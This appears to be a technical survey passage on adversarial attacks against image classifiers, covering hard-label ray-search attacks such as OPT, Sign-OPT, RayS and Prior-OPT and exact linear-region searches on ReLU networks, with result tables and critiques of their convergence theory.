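The advantage is that f usually varies continuously, whereas a label either flips or stays the same. For a flat boundary at distance h, for example, f = h/c, where c is the cosine of the angle between θ and the normal. If h = 0.5, raising c from 0.05 to 0.06 reduces f from 10 to 8.3.

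The attacker can measure f by binary search, using only labels. If a ray crosses the boundary somewhere in an interval of length 10, ten queries locate the crossing to within 0.01, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A ray may cross the boundary several times, so the attacker first walks outwards in small steps until the label changes, then runs the binary search on the last step.

### OPT: measuring slopes by binary search

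Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) introduced this formulation in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, with an attack called OPT. For each of 20 random directions u, OPT estimates the slope of f along u as (f(θ + βu) − f(θ))/β, with β = 0.005, and multiplies u by this slope. It then averages the results and moves θ in the opposite direction, using a line search to set the distance.

Measuring slopes with 200 finite differences takes about 2,000 queries at ten queries each. An accuracy of 0.01 is also too coarse, because dividing an error of 0.01 by β gives an error of 2 in the slope. Reducing the error in f to 0.00001 takes about 20 queries per search on the same interval. OPT saves some of these queries by starting each search near the previous value of f.

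On MNIST, OPT reached an average L2 distance of 1.05 after about 52,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, however, the Boundary Attack did slightly better, with a distance of 0.221 against OPT's 0.237 after about 141,000 queries each.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a stronger version of the Carlini–Wagner attack than Brendel and colleagues had, tuning for each image the constant that balances distance against misclassification. With this tuning, the attack beat both label-only attacks on all three datasets. Its untargeted perturbations were smaller than OPT's by 2 per cent on MNIST, 30 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 38 per cent on ImageNet.

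OPT needs no gradient from the model, so it also works on boosted decision trees, which have none. After 32,000 queries on a tree model with 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST, its perturbations had an average length of 0.55, about half the average on the convolutional network.

### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces each slope with its sign, which takes one query to find. The attacker turns θ slightly to θ + εu and submits the point at the old distance f(θ) along the new direction. If the label is unchanged, the boundary is farther away in that direction and the sign is +1. Otherwise it is nearer and the sign is −1. The attacker multiplies each of 200 random directions by its sign and uses the average in place of OPT's estimate.

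Signs contain less information than exact slopes, but each takes a tenth as many queries to measure, so they give a better gradient estimate for the same number of queries. Exact slopes along q perpendicular directions give an estimate whose squared cosine with the true gradient averages q/d, where d is the number of pixel values. Signs along the same directions give about 0.64q/d. With 2,000 queries, an attacker can measure either 200 slopes, for an average of 200/d, or 2,000 signs, for about 1,270/d.

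The table gives average L2 distances in untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset. The biased walk is Brunner and colleagues' attack without its surrogate.

| Attack | MNIST, 14,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 | ImageNet, 30,000 | ImageNet, 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.13 | 0.78 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| Biased walk | 1.68 | 0.24 | 13.27 | 12.88 |
| OPT | 1.76 | 0.33 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
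| Sign-OPT | 1.09 | 0.13 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

The biased walk barely improved on ImageNet after 30,000 queries, which fits the suspicion that smooth noise speeds up the early search but cannot finish it.

The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 0.88 on MNIST, 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 1.51 on ImageNet in the same experiment, so Sign-OPT beat it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is doubtful because in the OPT experiments, on a network of the same design and accuracy, Carlini–Wagner averaged 0.10, which is better than Sign-OPT's 0.13. On ImageNet, Sign-OPT's 1.21 beats both reported Carlini–Wagner averages, 1.51 and 1.94.

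Cheng and colleagues also prove a convergence bound. If f is smooth and its gradient is bounded, the expected size of the gradient after T steps with Q probes each is O(√d/√T + d/√Q). The second term does not shrink with more steps. On MNIST with 200 probes per step, it is about 55, ignoring the unknown constant, and reducing it to 1 would take over 600,000 probes per step. The bound is therefore of little use for predicting how the attack performs in practice.

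### RayS: flipping signs for L-infinity

Under the L-infinity norm, changing every pixel value by r gives a perturbation of the same size as changing only one by r. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) therefore searches only over patterns of +1 and −1, one sign per pixel value, for the pattern that needs the smallest r to change the label.

A linear classifier shows why flipping signs can work. The score changes by r times the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the sign of the perturbation at its pixel. Once a pattern of signs reaches the boundary, flipping one sign reduces the r needed to reach it exactly when that pixel was moving the score away from the boundary. The attacker can therefore choose each pixel's sign separately, and one pass over all the pixels finds the exact minimum if limits on pixel values are ignored.

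Testing a sign flip for each value in a 150,528-value photograph would take at least 150,528 queries, so RayS begins with large blocks. It starts from a pattern of all +1s and flips the whole pattern, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. For each flip, it submits the new pattern at the current best r. If the label is still the original one, the flip cannot help, and RayS discards it after that single query. Otherwise, a binary search finds the smaller r.

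Chen and Gu prove that, given enough queries, the pixel-by-pixel version ends at a pattern that no single flip can improve, although flipping two pixels together might.

RayS works very well for untargeted attacks. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on an ImageNet network with a perturbation limit of 0.03, it succeeded on 93 per cent of images after 5,000 queries, against 19 per cent for HopSkipJumpAttack and 8 per cent for Sign-OPT. It can also expose weak evaluations. On several published defences, Chen and Gu measured robust accuracy up to 28 per cent lower with RayS than with PGD, even though PGD had full access to the models.

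### Starting from a better pattern

The all-ones pattern brightens the entire image, which is rarely an efficient way to change its label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which chooses its starting pattern without using any queries. It splits the image into small blocks and measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies between them. It then draws random noise with the same variances, converts it to pixels and keeps only the signs. On a ResNet-50, the resulting patterns reached the boundary at a median L-infinity distance of 0.069, compared with 0.533 for RayS's all-ones start.

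DPAttack uses a few more queries to choose the block size and compare this start with a pattern of coloured squares. It then flips signs as RayS does, but its smallest units are runs of neighbouring pixels with the same sign. With 8 by 8 blocks, an ImageNet photograph has about 11,000 of these units instead of 150,528.

The table gives the percentage of untargeted attacks that succeeded on 200 images per model, with a limit of 0.05. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, was tested on photographs of everyday objects. ADBA is a variant of RayS that compares two flips at a time instead of measuring r precisely for each.

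| Queries | ResNet-50: RayS | ADBA | DPAttack | CLIP: RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 39.5 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 67.5 |
| 1,000 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| 3,000 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 88.5 |

DPAttack's advantage over RayS is largest with very few queries and almost disappears on ResNet-50 by 3,000 queries. It is also small on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, where DPAttack succeeded on 48.5 per cent of images within 1,000 queries and RayS on 44.5 per cent.

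The theory behind DPAttack is weaker than these results. One theorem gives the number of random sign patterns an attacker must draw to find one with a given cosine similarity to the gradient. By this formula, a 50% chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 requires about 15 trillion patterns. But the formula applies to sampling without feedback, whereas RayS keeps each improvement and builds on it.

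Another theorem gives a lower bound on how well the block search's final pattern agrees with the signs of the gradient. Expressed as a cosine, the bound is the average size of the derivatives divided by the largest, reduced by the errors made in choosing blocks. If the average is a hundredth of the largest, the theorem guarantees a cosine of only 0.01, even if the search makes no errors. Even a perfect match with the gradient's signs would only reproduce FGSM, a one-step attack that often misses the minimum by a wide margin.

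The explanation for the good start is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues argue that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. For brightness, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 on a vision transformer but 0.03 on ResNet-50, although they found that all their models were most sensitive to the brightness channel. The start still worked well on ResNet-50, so something else must contribute.

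### Reaching a chosen class

RayS performs poorly in targeted attacks because few sign patterns lead to any particular class. When Yuan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, it failed on all of them, even with 5,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.2. Their attack, GuidedRay, starts from an image of the target class. It varies that image by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, then subtracts the original image and keeps the signs of the differences. It uses one query to test whether a point along this sign direction has the target label. If it does, GuidedRay runs RayS's block search from that direction. Otherwise, it tries another variation.

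The table gives targeted success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using a limit of 0.03 for both.

| Queries | CIFAR-10: RayS | GuidedRay | CIFAR-100: RayS | GuidedRay | ImageNet: RayS | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| 1,000 | 14.1 | 31.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| 5,000 | 38.9 | 81.0 | 3.0 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 40.2 |

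Most of the gain comes from trying many starting directions. RayS improved only modestly on CIFAR-100 when it started from a single unmodified target image. Using 30 target images instead of one raised GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries from 40 to 77 per cent. In untargeted attacks, where almost any starting direction works, GuidedRay and RayS were nearly tied on ImageNet, at 93.9 and 93.4 per cent.

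Yuan and colleagues report that the one-query test accepts 47 per cent of directions from unmodified ImageNet target images. This supporting figure is hard to believe, because when they scanned 200 distances along such directions, only 10 per cent of the directions ever reached the target class, and testing one distance should not succeed more often than testing 200. The difference might arise because they clipped pixels to the valid range in the scan, while their formula for the one-query test does not include clipping.

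### Directions from surrogate models

In a large image, random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient of f, so even a rough estimate of the gradient's direction, which a surrogate model can provide, helps an attacker a lot. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) report in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* that, with a budget of only 100 or 250 queries, an attack guided by a surrogate succeeded about five times as often as the attacks they compared it with.

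Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, brought surrogates to ray search. The ideal hint is the gradient of the surrogate's own f, but binary search has no derivative. They get around this with the surrogate's margin m, the logit of the original class minus the largest other logit. On the surrogate's boundary, m(θ, f(θ)) = 0. Differentiating gives

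∇f = −(∂m/∂θ)/(∂m/∂λ),

where λ is the distance along the ray. The denominator is a single number, so ∇f is parallel to ∂m/∂θ, which the attacker can compute by backpropagation. None of this uses queries to the target.

The attacker must then decide how much to trust the surrogate's direction. Prior-Sign-OPT, the simpler of the two attacks, treats it as one more probe and queries the target only for a sign. This gives a good direction too little weight. Even if the surrogate's direction were exactly right, averaging it with 199 irrelevant probes would produce an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is only 1/√200, or about 0.07.

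Prior-OPT uses binary search on the target to measure the slope along each surrogate direction and along the average of the signed random probes. It then combines these directions, weighting each by its slope. If the surrogate direction has cosine α with the true gradient, the expected squared cosine between the combined estimate and the true gradient is α² plus roughly what the random probes would contribute alone. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image and a budget of 200 directions, an α of 0.1 raises the typical cosine from 0.03 to 0.10.

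The table gives Prior-OPT's mean L2 distances after 10,000 untargeted queries on ImageNet. The row with no surrogates is Sign-OPT.

| Surrogates | ResNet-101 | Swin | GC ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 9.90 | 7.19 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 9.63 | 5.95 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 4.90 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.58 | 2.16 |

The single surrogate was a ResNet-50, which helped greatly against its close relative ResNet-101 but hardly helped against Swin, a transformer. Adding ConViT, which has a transformer design, halved the distance on Swin. On another transformer, ViT, the ResNet-50 surrogate made the result worse than Sign-OPT's (5.20 against 4.57). Measuring slopes along unhelpful directions takes queries that the attacker could have used elsewhere.

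Surrogates were less reliable in targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4 with two surrogates, Prior-OPT's mean distance was 17.98, compared with 16.28 for Sign-OPT and 10.77 for Prior-Sign-OPT. One difficulty is that a ray that reaches the target class on the target model may never reach it on the surrogate. The attacker then has to substitute another class when computing the hint.

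These attacks depend only on the gradients of a surrogate model that the attacker controls. A target that masks its gradients still returns labels, and the target's f depends only on those labels. Masking therefore affects neither the surrogate's gradient nor the slopes that Prior-OPT measures. The attacker can choose an ordinary surrogate with usable gradients, and because the hint comes from logits, a saturated softmax does not affect it.

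The hint's usefulness depends on whether the surrogate's boundary and the target's boundary face in similar directions. If a defence has greatly changed the target's boundary, α will be small and Prior-OPT will give the hint little weight. If the attacker copies the defence into the surrogate, the surrogate may mask its own gradients and give a useless hint. Ma and colleagues tested defended networks with adversarially trained surrogates and got their best results using two such surrogates. They did not test targets chosen for masked gradients, so it is unknown how large α would be for those targets.

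### Adding momentum

Ordinary gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Xu and colleagues' ARS-OPT attack adds a form of momentum. It keeps the current direction θ and a vector m that accumulates earlier moves. At each step it mixes the two into a "lookahead" direction, estimates the gradient of f there, and uses the estimate to update both θ and m. PARS-OPT adds surrogate directions to ARS-OPT, weighted as in Prior-OPT.

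The table gives mean L2 distances from the same ImageNet tests as the previous section's comparison. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT used two surrogates. The subspace version of ARS-OPT draws its probes from images of 56 by 56 pixels.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
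| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 53.40 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 41.91 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| Prior-OPT | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 | 12.73 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT, subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 23.04 | 3.99 | 3.79 |

Momentum helped most in targeted attacks, cutting Sign-OPT's distance on Swin by about two thirds. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT. Surrogates gave large gains in untargeted attacks but almost none in targeted attacks that already used momentum. When Xu and colleagues added the two surrogates to the subspace version, its targeted distances rose to 8.33 and 4.80.

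They also attacked a CLIP model with untargeted perturbations. After 10,000 queries, the mean distance was 35.7 for Sign-OPT, 24.0 for ARS-OPT, 10.4 for Prior-OPT and 8.4 for PARS-OPT. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT again used two surrogates.

### What the O(1/T²) rate assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm gets within O(1/T²) of the smallest value of f after T steps, compared with O(ln T/T) for Sign-OPT. They assume that f is smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a limited rate, and convex, meaning its value at the midpoint between two inputs is never more than the average of its values at those inputs.

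The ray distance f is not convex even for a flat boundary. Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 and its normal is (1, 0). Then f is 1 at θ = (1, 0) and 1.41 at θ = (10, 10). If f were convex, its value at the midpoint, (5.5, 5), would be at most the average of these two values, 1.21, but it is 1.35.

Lengthening θ leaves f unchanged, so θ·∇f = 0 everywhere. Differentiating this gives Hθ = −∇f, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and therefore θᵀHθ = 0. If f were convex, Hθ would have to be zero, and so would the gradient. A smooth f can therefore be convex only in regions where it is constant, and the attacker cannot reduce it there.

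A version of the theorem for angles might avoid this problem, since h/c is a convex function of the angle between θ and the normal. But f could still have local minima like those that can trap HopSkipJumpAttack, and a convex function can't have such minima. A linear classifier with three classes produces one if two of its boundaries lie on opposite sides of x at different distances.

The rate would also be of little use at realistic query budgets. The bound begins to fall as 1/T² only when T times the expected squared cosine of the gradient estimate is large. With 200 probes on a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the squared cosine is about 0.0005. A budget of 20,000 queries allows at most 100 such steps, so the product is at most 0.05 and the theorem guarantees almost no progress. In the 56 by 56 subspace the product is about 1.4, which may partly explain why that version did so well in targeted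 attacks.

Smoothness also fails for ReLU networks. Their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at edges, and the gradient of f jumps whenever the ray moves from one piece to another. The distance itself can also jump when the ray moves past the tip of a misclassified region and meets the boundary much farther away.

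## Solving for the minimum inside the linear regions of a ReLU network

The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. An attacker who knows the weights can write down the equation of any piece and calculate the point on it nearest the input, almost as easily as for a linear classifier. Choosing which pieces to check is the hard part, because a large network has far too many to check them all.

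### The affine function inside one region

Run the network on any input y and record which hidden neurons are active. For layer k, let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. As long as the pattern stays the same, applying the layer's ReLUs is the same as multiplying by Dₖ. If layer k has weights Wₖ and biases bₖ, its incoming sums at an input z are therefore Vₖz + aₖ, where

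V₁ = W₁ and a₁ = b₁,

Vₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁Vₖ₋₁ and aₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

At the output layer, this gives the logits as an affine function, Vz + a.

The function matches the network only where the activation pattern stays the same. An active neuron's incoming sum must be at least zero and an inactive neuron's at most zero, so each hidden neuron contributes one linear inequality. Together the inequalities define y's linear region, which is a polytope. The largest network in Croce and Hein's 2018 experiments had 10,240 hidden neurons, so each of its regions had 10,240 inequalities.

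Suppose the original image x has class c. To find the nearest point in this region where a rival class l catches up, the attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to (V_l − V_c)(x + δ) + a_l − a_c ≥ 0,

where V_l is the row of V for class l. The point x + δ must also satisfy the region's inequalities and have valid pixel values. The attacker repeats this for each rival and keeps the smallest δ. If the boundary with some rival doesn't pass through the region, that problem usually has no solution.

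All the constraints are linear, so the norm determines the type of problem. For L2, the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, which is a convex quadratic program. L-infinity and L1 give linear programs, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) write out with extra variables in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*. For L-infinity, the attacker minimises a number t, subject to −t ≤ δᵢ ≤ t for every pixel. For L1, each pixel has its own bound tᵢ, and the attacker minimises the sum of these bounds. Standard solvers find the exact minimum for all three norms.

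DeepFool uses the same affine function but leaves out the region's inequalities, so its step can land outside the region, where the function no longer matches the network. Including the inequalities prevents this but makes the optimization problem much larger.

### An example with two ReLUs

Suppose a classifier with two inputs keeps its label as long as

m = 2 − relu(x₁) − 3·relu(x₂ − 1)

is positive. The original input is x = (0.5, 0.5), and the inputs can take any value. At x the first ReLU is active and the second is not, so m = 2 − x₁ nearby. Its gradient is (−1, 0), which shows no sign that x₂ matters.

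An attacker who starts at x and follows the gradient increases x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The gradient is constant along this path, which reaches the boundary at (2, 0.5), a distance of 1.5 from x. The two ReLUs divide the plane into four regions, and solving the quadratic program in each one gives a different answer.

| Region | m inside the region | Nearest boundary point | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
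| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 1 (contains x) | 2 − x₁ | (2, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 1 | 5 − x₁ − 3x₂ | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.949 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 1 | 5 − 3x₂ | (0, 1.667) | 1.269 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 1 | 2 | None | – |

The minimal L2 perturbation is therefore (0.3, 0.9), with length 0.949. The gradient-based perturbation is 58 per cent longer, even though the gradient was correct and nonzero. The same region also contains the L1 minimum, at the point (0.5, 1.5) and a distance of 1, and the L-infinity minimum, at the point (1.25, 1.25) and a distance of 0.75.

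Random restarts would help a gradient-based attack here, because about 20 per cent of the points within distance 1 of x have x₂ above 1, where the gradient shows the steeper slope. But in a 784-pixel image where one particular pixel had to rise by half the radius, a point drawn uniformly from the ball would almost never satisfy this condition.

### Why moving to the next region fails

After solving one region, it seems natural to continue in a neighboring one. Jordan and colleagues proved that, except in degenerate cases, crossing a single facet (one flat side of the polytope) switches exactly one ReLU. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes this switch as flipping one bit in the activation pattern and calls the resulting exploration "polytope marching".

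However, Croce and Hein found that the solution of the quadratic program usually lies where many facets meet. If 20 neurons have an incoming sum of zero at the solution, each can switch on or off, so about a million regions (2²⁰) can meet there. Checking them all is infeasible, and they may all contain only worse perturbations.

An exhaustive search of adjacent regions works on very small networks. Jordan and colleagues' method, GeoCert, keeps a list of facets ordered by distance from x and always crosses the nearest one. In the two-ReLU example, it first crosses the lines x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, both at distance 0.5, then two more facets at distance 0.707. The next item on its list is the piece of decision boundary at distance 0.949. GeoCert has already explored everything closer, so 0.949 must be the exact minimum.

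GeoCert took an average of 22 seconds to find the exact L2 minimum on a network with 40 hidden neurons that classifies digits as ones or sevens. With 60 hidden neurons, it did not finish within five minutes.

In *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) sped up this kind of search by measuring the distance to each facet's whole hyperplane, which takes a dot product instead of a quadratic program. Their method only decides whether an adversarial input exists within a fixed distance, and it sometimes returns "unknown" because the nearest point on a hyperplane may lie outside the region. They gave both methods two minutes for each of 100 MNIST images, at an L2 distance of 0.25. The table gives the number of images on which each method timed out.

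| Hidden layers | GeoCert | Fast projections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 9 | 1 |
| 6 layers of 20 | 42 | 7 |
| 9 layers of 20 | 80 | 37 |
| 3 layers of 40 | 73 | 37 |

Projections were much faster, but still timed out on over a third of the images for the last two networks, which have only 180 and 120 hidden neurons. They scaled further on networks trained to be easy to verify, including a convolutional CIFAR-10 network on which they never timed out at a distance of 0.1. However, an attacker can't assume the target was trained this way.

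### Sampling regions at random

Croce and Hein therefore checked only the regions that contained randomly drawn points. Solving the quadratic program in one of these regions gives the best perturbation in the whole region, not just near the point. Larger regions are more likely to be drawn, which helps because they cover more of the input space.

The attack starts with DeepFool's perturbation, shortened by a binary search, and solves the region that contains the original image. Then it alternates between two kinds of search:

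1. In the exploration step, it keeps ten good perturbations, allowing new ones up to 1.5 times as long as the best. It draws ten random points around each, solves their regions, and repeats this five times.
2. In the local step, it draws ten points around the best perturbation alone.

The cycle runs three times. If the best perturbation has length u, the random points lie within u of their centre in the first cycle, u/2 in the second and u/3 in the third. The attack draws at most 1,531 points per image and never solves the same region twice.

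The search samples uniformly in direction and in radius. If it sampled uniformly from a high-dimensional ball, it would almost never try a nearby region. In 784 dimensions, for example, more than 99.9 per cent of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1 per cent of its radius.

Croce and Hein tested the attack on 18 fully connected networks with 1, 5 or 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The networks classified MNIST digits, German traffic signs or CIFAR-10 photographs, and half of them had adversarial training. For each image, they divided the L2 length of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation by the L2 length of the region search's perturbation. The table gives the average ratio, so values above 1 mean the region search found smaller perturbations.

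| Data | 1 layer, ordinary | 1 layer, adversarial | 5 layers, ordinary | 5 layers, adversarial | 10 layers, ordinary | 10 layers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.029 | 1.066 | 1.021 | 1.013 | 0.989 | 0.997 |
| Traffic signs | 1.064 | 1.065 | 1.034 | 1.036 | 1.023 | 1.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.090 | 1.080 | 1.082 | 1.065 | 1.073 | 1.079 |

The region search beat Carlini–Wagner on average perturbation length on 16 of the 18 networks, by 1.3 to 9 per cent. The ratio of 0.997 also overstates how well Carlini–Wagner did, because the average excludes the 61 of 500 images for which it found no adversarial example. DeepFool's perturbations were 5 to 111 per cent longer on average than those of the region search. On two very small networks where an exact solver could find the true minimum, the region search matched it on all 50 test images.

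The region search did much worse on some images than its averages suggest. On one MNIST image, Carlini–Wagner found a perturbation 27 per cent as long as the region search's. To see whether the search was stuck or needed more time, Croce and Hein took the 79 images on which it did worst against one network and restarted it from its own results. At first, Carlini–Wagner's perturbations averaged 0.865 times the length of the region search's. After seven runs, the ratio was 0.930, and the region search had found the shorter perturbation on only 24 of the 79 images. Longer runs therefore improve the results, but slowly.

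### Scaling to millions of neurons

The 2018 attack handled about 10,000 neurons, all in fully connected layers. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended it to convolutional and residual networks, the largest with 2,883,593 neurons.

The new layer types needed little new theory. Convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and batch normalisation (with its settings fixed after training) are affine, so they add no inequalities. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several values, so it is affine as long as the same value stays largest. Enforcing this takes one inequality for each of the other values.

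Scaling up the search was harder, and it took three changes.

**Biased sampling.** The new version keeps only the best perturbation δ and draws each new point near x + δ, because the decision boundary continues from one region into the next. Each point's distance from x + δ is ‖δ‖u^γ, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With γ = 6, the median distance is 1.6 per cent of ‖δ‖, compared with 50 per cent in the first cycle of the 2018 search. The sampling also favours the side of x + δ that faces the original image, but does not exclude the far side.

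The exact settings mattered little for the most part. On MNIST and the traffic signs, every degree of bias towards the original image led to similar final distances, though the search often reached them sooner with more bias. Values of γ from 3 to 9 also gave similar results, but γ = 1 was much worse on MNIST. On the ordinary traffic-sign network, searching about 15 regions was enough to get close to the final result. Some of that network's regions were so large that a single one contained two boundary images that looked quite different, which helps explain how a search can succeed after checking so few.

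**Early stopping.** Most regions contain nothing better than the current best, and solving them exactly is a waste of time. Croce and colleagues avoid this by working on the dual problem, which produces lower bounds on the answer. Write the region's constraints and the class constraint together as Az ≤ b, and ignore the pixel limits for simplicity. For any vector μ of non-negative multipliers, one per constraint, half the squared distance from x to the nearest allowed point is at least

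μ·(Ax − b) − ½‖Aᵀμ‖².

The solver adjusts μ to raise this bound. Once the bound exceeds half the squared length of the current best perturbation, the region can't contain an improvement, so the solver abandons it.

In the two-ReLU example, suppose the attacker has found the perturbation of length 0.949, for which half the squared length is 0.45. In the region with x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 1, the class constraint is −3z₂ ≤ −5. This constraint alone gives a lower bound of 3.5μ − 4.5μ² on half the squared length. A rough guess of μ = 0.2 gives 0.52, which is above 0.45, so the attacker can discard the region without calculating its true distance of 1.269.

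The matrix A has roughly one row per neuron and one column per pixel value. For the largest network, that is about 8.9 billion entries, or 35 gigabytes in 32-bit floats. Croce and colleagues never store A, because their solver only needs to multiply it by a vector z and its transpose by a vector μ. The rows of A are parts of the network's Jacobian (derivatives of the neurons' incoming sums with respect to the pixels), so automatic differentiation can compute Az with one forward pass and Aᵀμ with a forward and a backward pass. The solver therefore needs little more memory than the network and runs entirely on a GPU.

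Rows of very different lengths slow the solver down, and calculating every row's length would take too many passes. Rows in the same layer tend to have similar lengths, so Croce and colleagues measure ten rows from each layer and rescale the whole layer by their average length.

The solver stops after 500 iterations, so its answer may slightly violate the constraints. The attack checks each answer by running the network on it. If the label has not changed, the attack searches slightly farther along the same line, but never beyond the length of the best perturbation found so far. So an inexact solution can make the attack miss an improvement but can't produce a false success. The new solver was about a thousand times faster than the commercial one that Croce and Hein used on a CPU.

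### Comparison with PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool

Croce and colleagues tested three networks on each dataset: one trained normally, one adversarially trained for L2 and one adversarially trained for L-infinity. They measured robust accuracy on 500 images at five L2 thresholds per network. For each network and threshold, an attack's gap is the robust accuracy under that attack minus the lowest under any of the attacks, so zero is best. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

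| Attack | MNIST: average | Worst | Traffic signs: average | Worst | CIFAR-10: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 23.7 | 78.0 | 3.6 | 16.0 | 6.9 | 22.8 |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 10.1 | 50.4 | 2.4 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 20.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 16.8 | 61.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepFool | 31.4 | 90.0 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Linear regions | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

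The region search had the smallest worst-case gap on all three datasets. On traffic signs, it was the best attack or tied for best in all 15 combinations of network and threshold. Its largest lead there was on the network trained for L-infinity, where it reduced robust accuracy to 7.2 per cent at a distance of 1.25, compared with 11.4 per cent for Carlini–Wagner.

The region search's large average lead on MNIST comes almost entirely from the Madry MNIST network. On the other two MNIST networks, the average gap was 0.7 points for PGD with 10,000 starts and 0.8 for the region search. The region search's worst result, five points behind PGD, was on the network trained for L2. PGD with massive restarting can therefore match the region search on some networks and fail badly on another. The region search is still the safer choice for an evaluator who doesn't know in advance which kind of network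 they have.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner was better on average, by about one image in 500. Croce and colleagues suggest that these networks are less robust, so even weak attacks can find nearly minimal perturbations. The region search was also limited to at most 1,200 regions per image, compared with 2,500 on MNIST and 7,500 on traffic signs. In 2018, by contrast, the region search had its largest lead over Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10. The 2018 networks were fully connected, whereas these were convolutional, and the Carlini–Wagner settings also differed, so it is hard to say what caused the change.

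The region search did better on networks trained so that their robustness is partly provable. Croce and colleagues attacked eight of these, four on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, at larger distances than those used in training. The region search had the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, in 39 of 40 combinations. For one MNIST network, trained against L-infinity perturbations, robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2 was 41 per cent under Carlini–Wagner, 27 per cent under PGD with 10,000 starts and 5 per cent under the region search.

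Network size alone gave the region search no clear advantage. On two residual CIFAR-10 networks with 2.9 million neurons each, the region search and PGD with 1,000 starts were within three percentage points of each other at every threshold, a difference of at most three images in a test of only 100. Croce and colleagues left out Carlini–Wagner because its default settings gave no meaningful results on these networks.

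The region search is also slow. On the smaller, ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which has about 375,000 neurons, it took 150 hours to attack 500 images on one GPU, or 18 minutes per image. Carlini–Wagner took 55 hours and DeepFool less than a minute. PGD with 10,000 starts took 18 hours for one threshold, so running each of the five thresholds from scratch would take about 90 hours.

A faster gradient-based attack, FAB, soon outperformed the region search. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, which compared five L2 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 100 restarts, FAB had an average gap of 0.13 points and a worst gap of 1.6. The region search came next among the established attacks, with an average gap of 1.54 and a worst gap of 13.6, while PGD and Carlini–Wagner both had average gaps of more than nine points.

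### What "gradient-free" means here

The region search is gradient-free only in the sense that it never moves an image up or down the slope of the network's loss. Both papers on it call it gradient-free, which can be misleading because it uses other gradients. Every inequality in the search contains a derivative of some neuron with respect to the pixels, and the solver takes gradient steps on the multipliers μ of the quadratic program.

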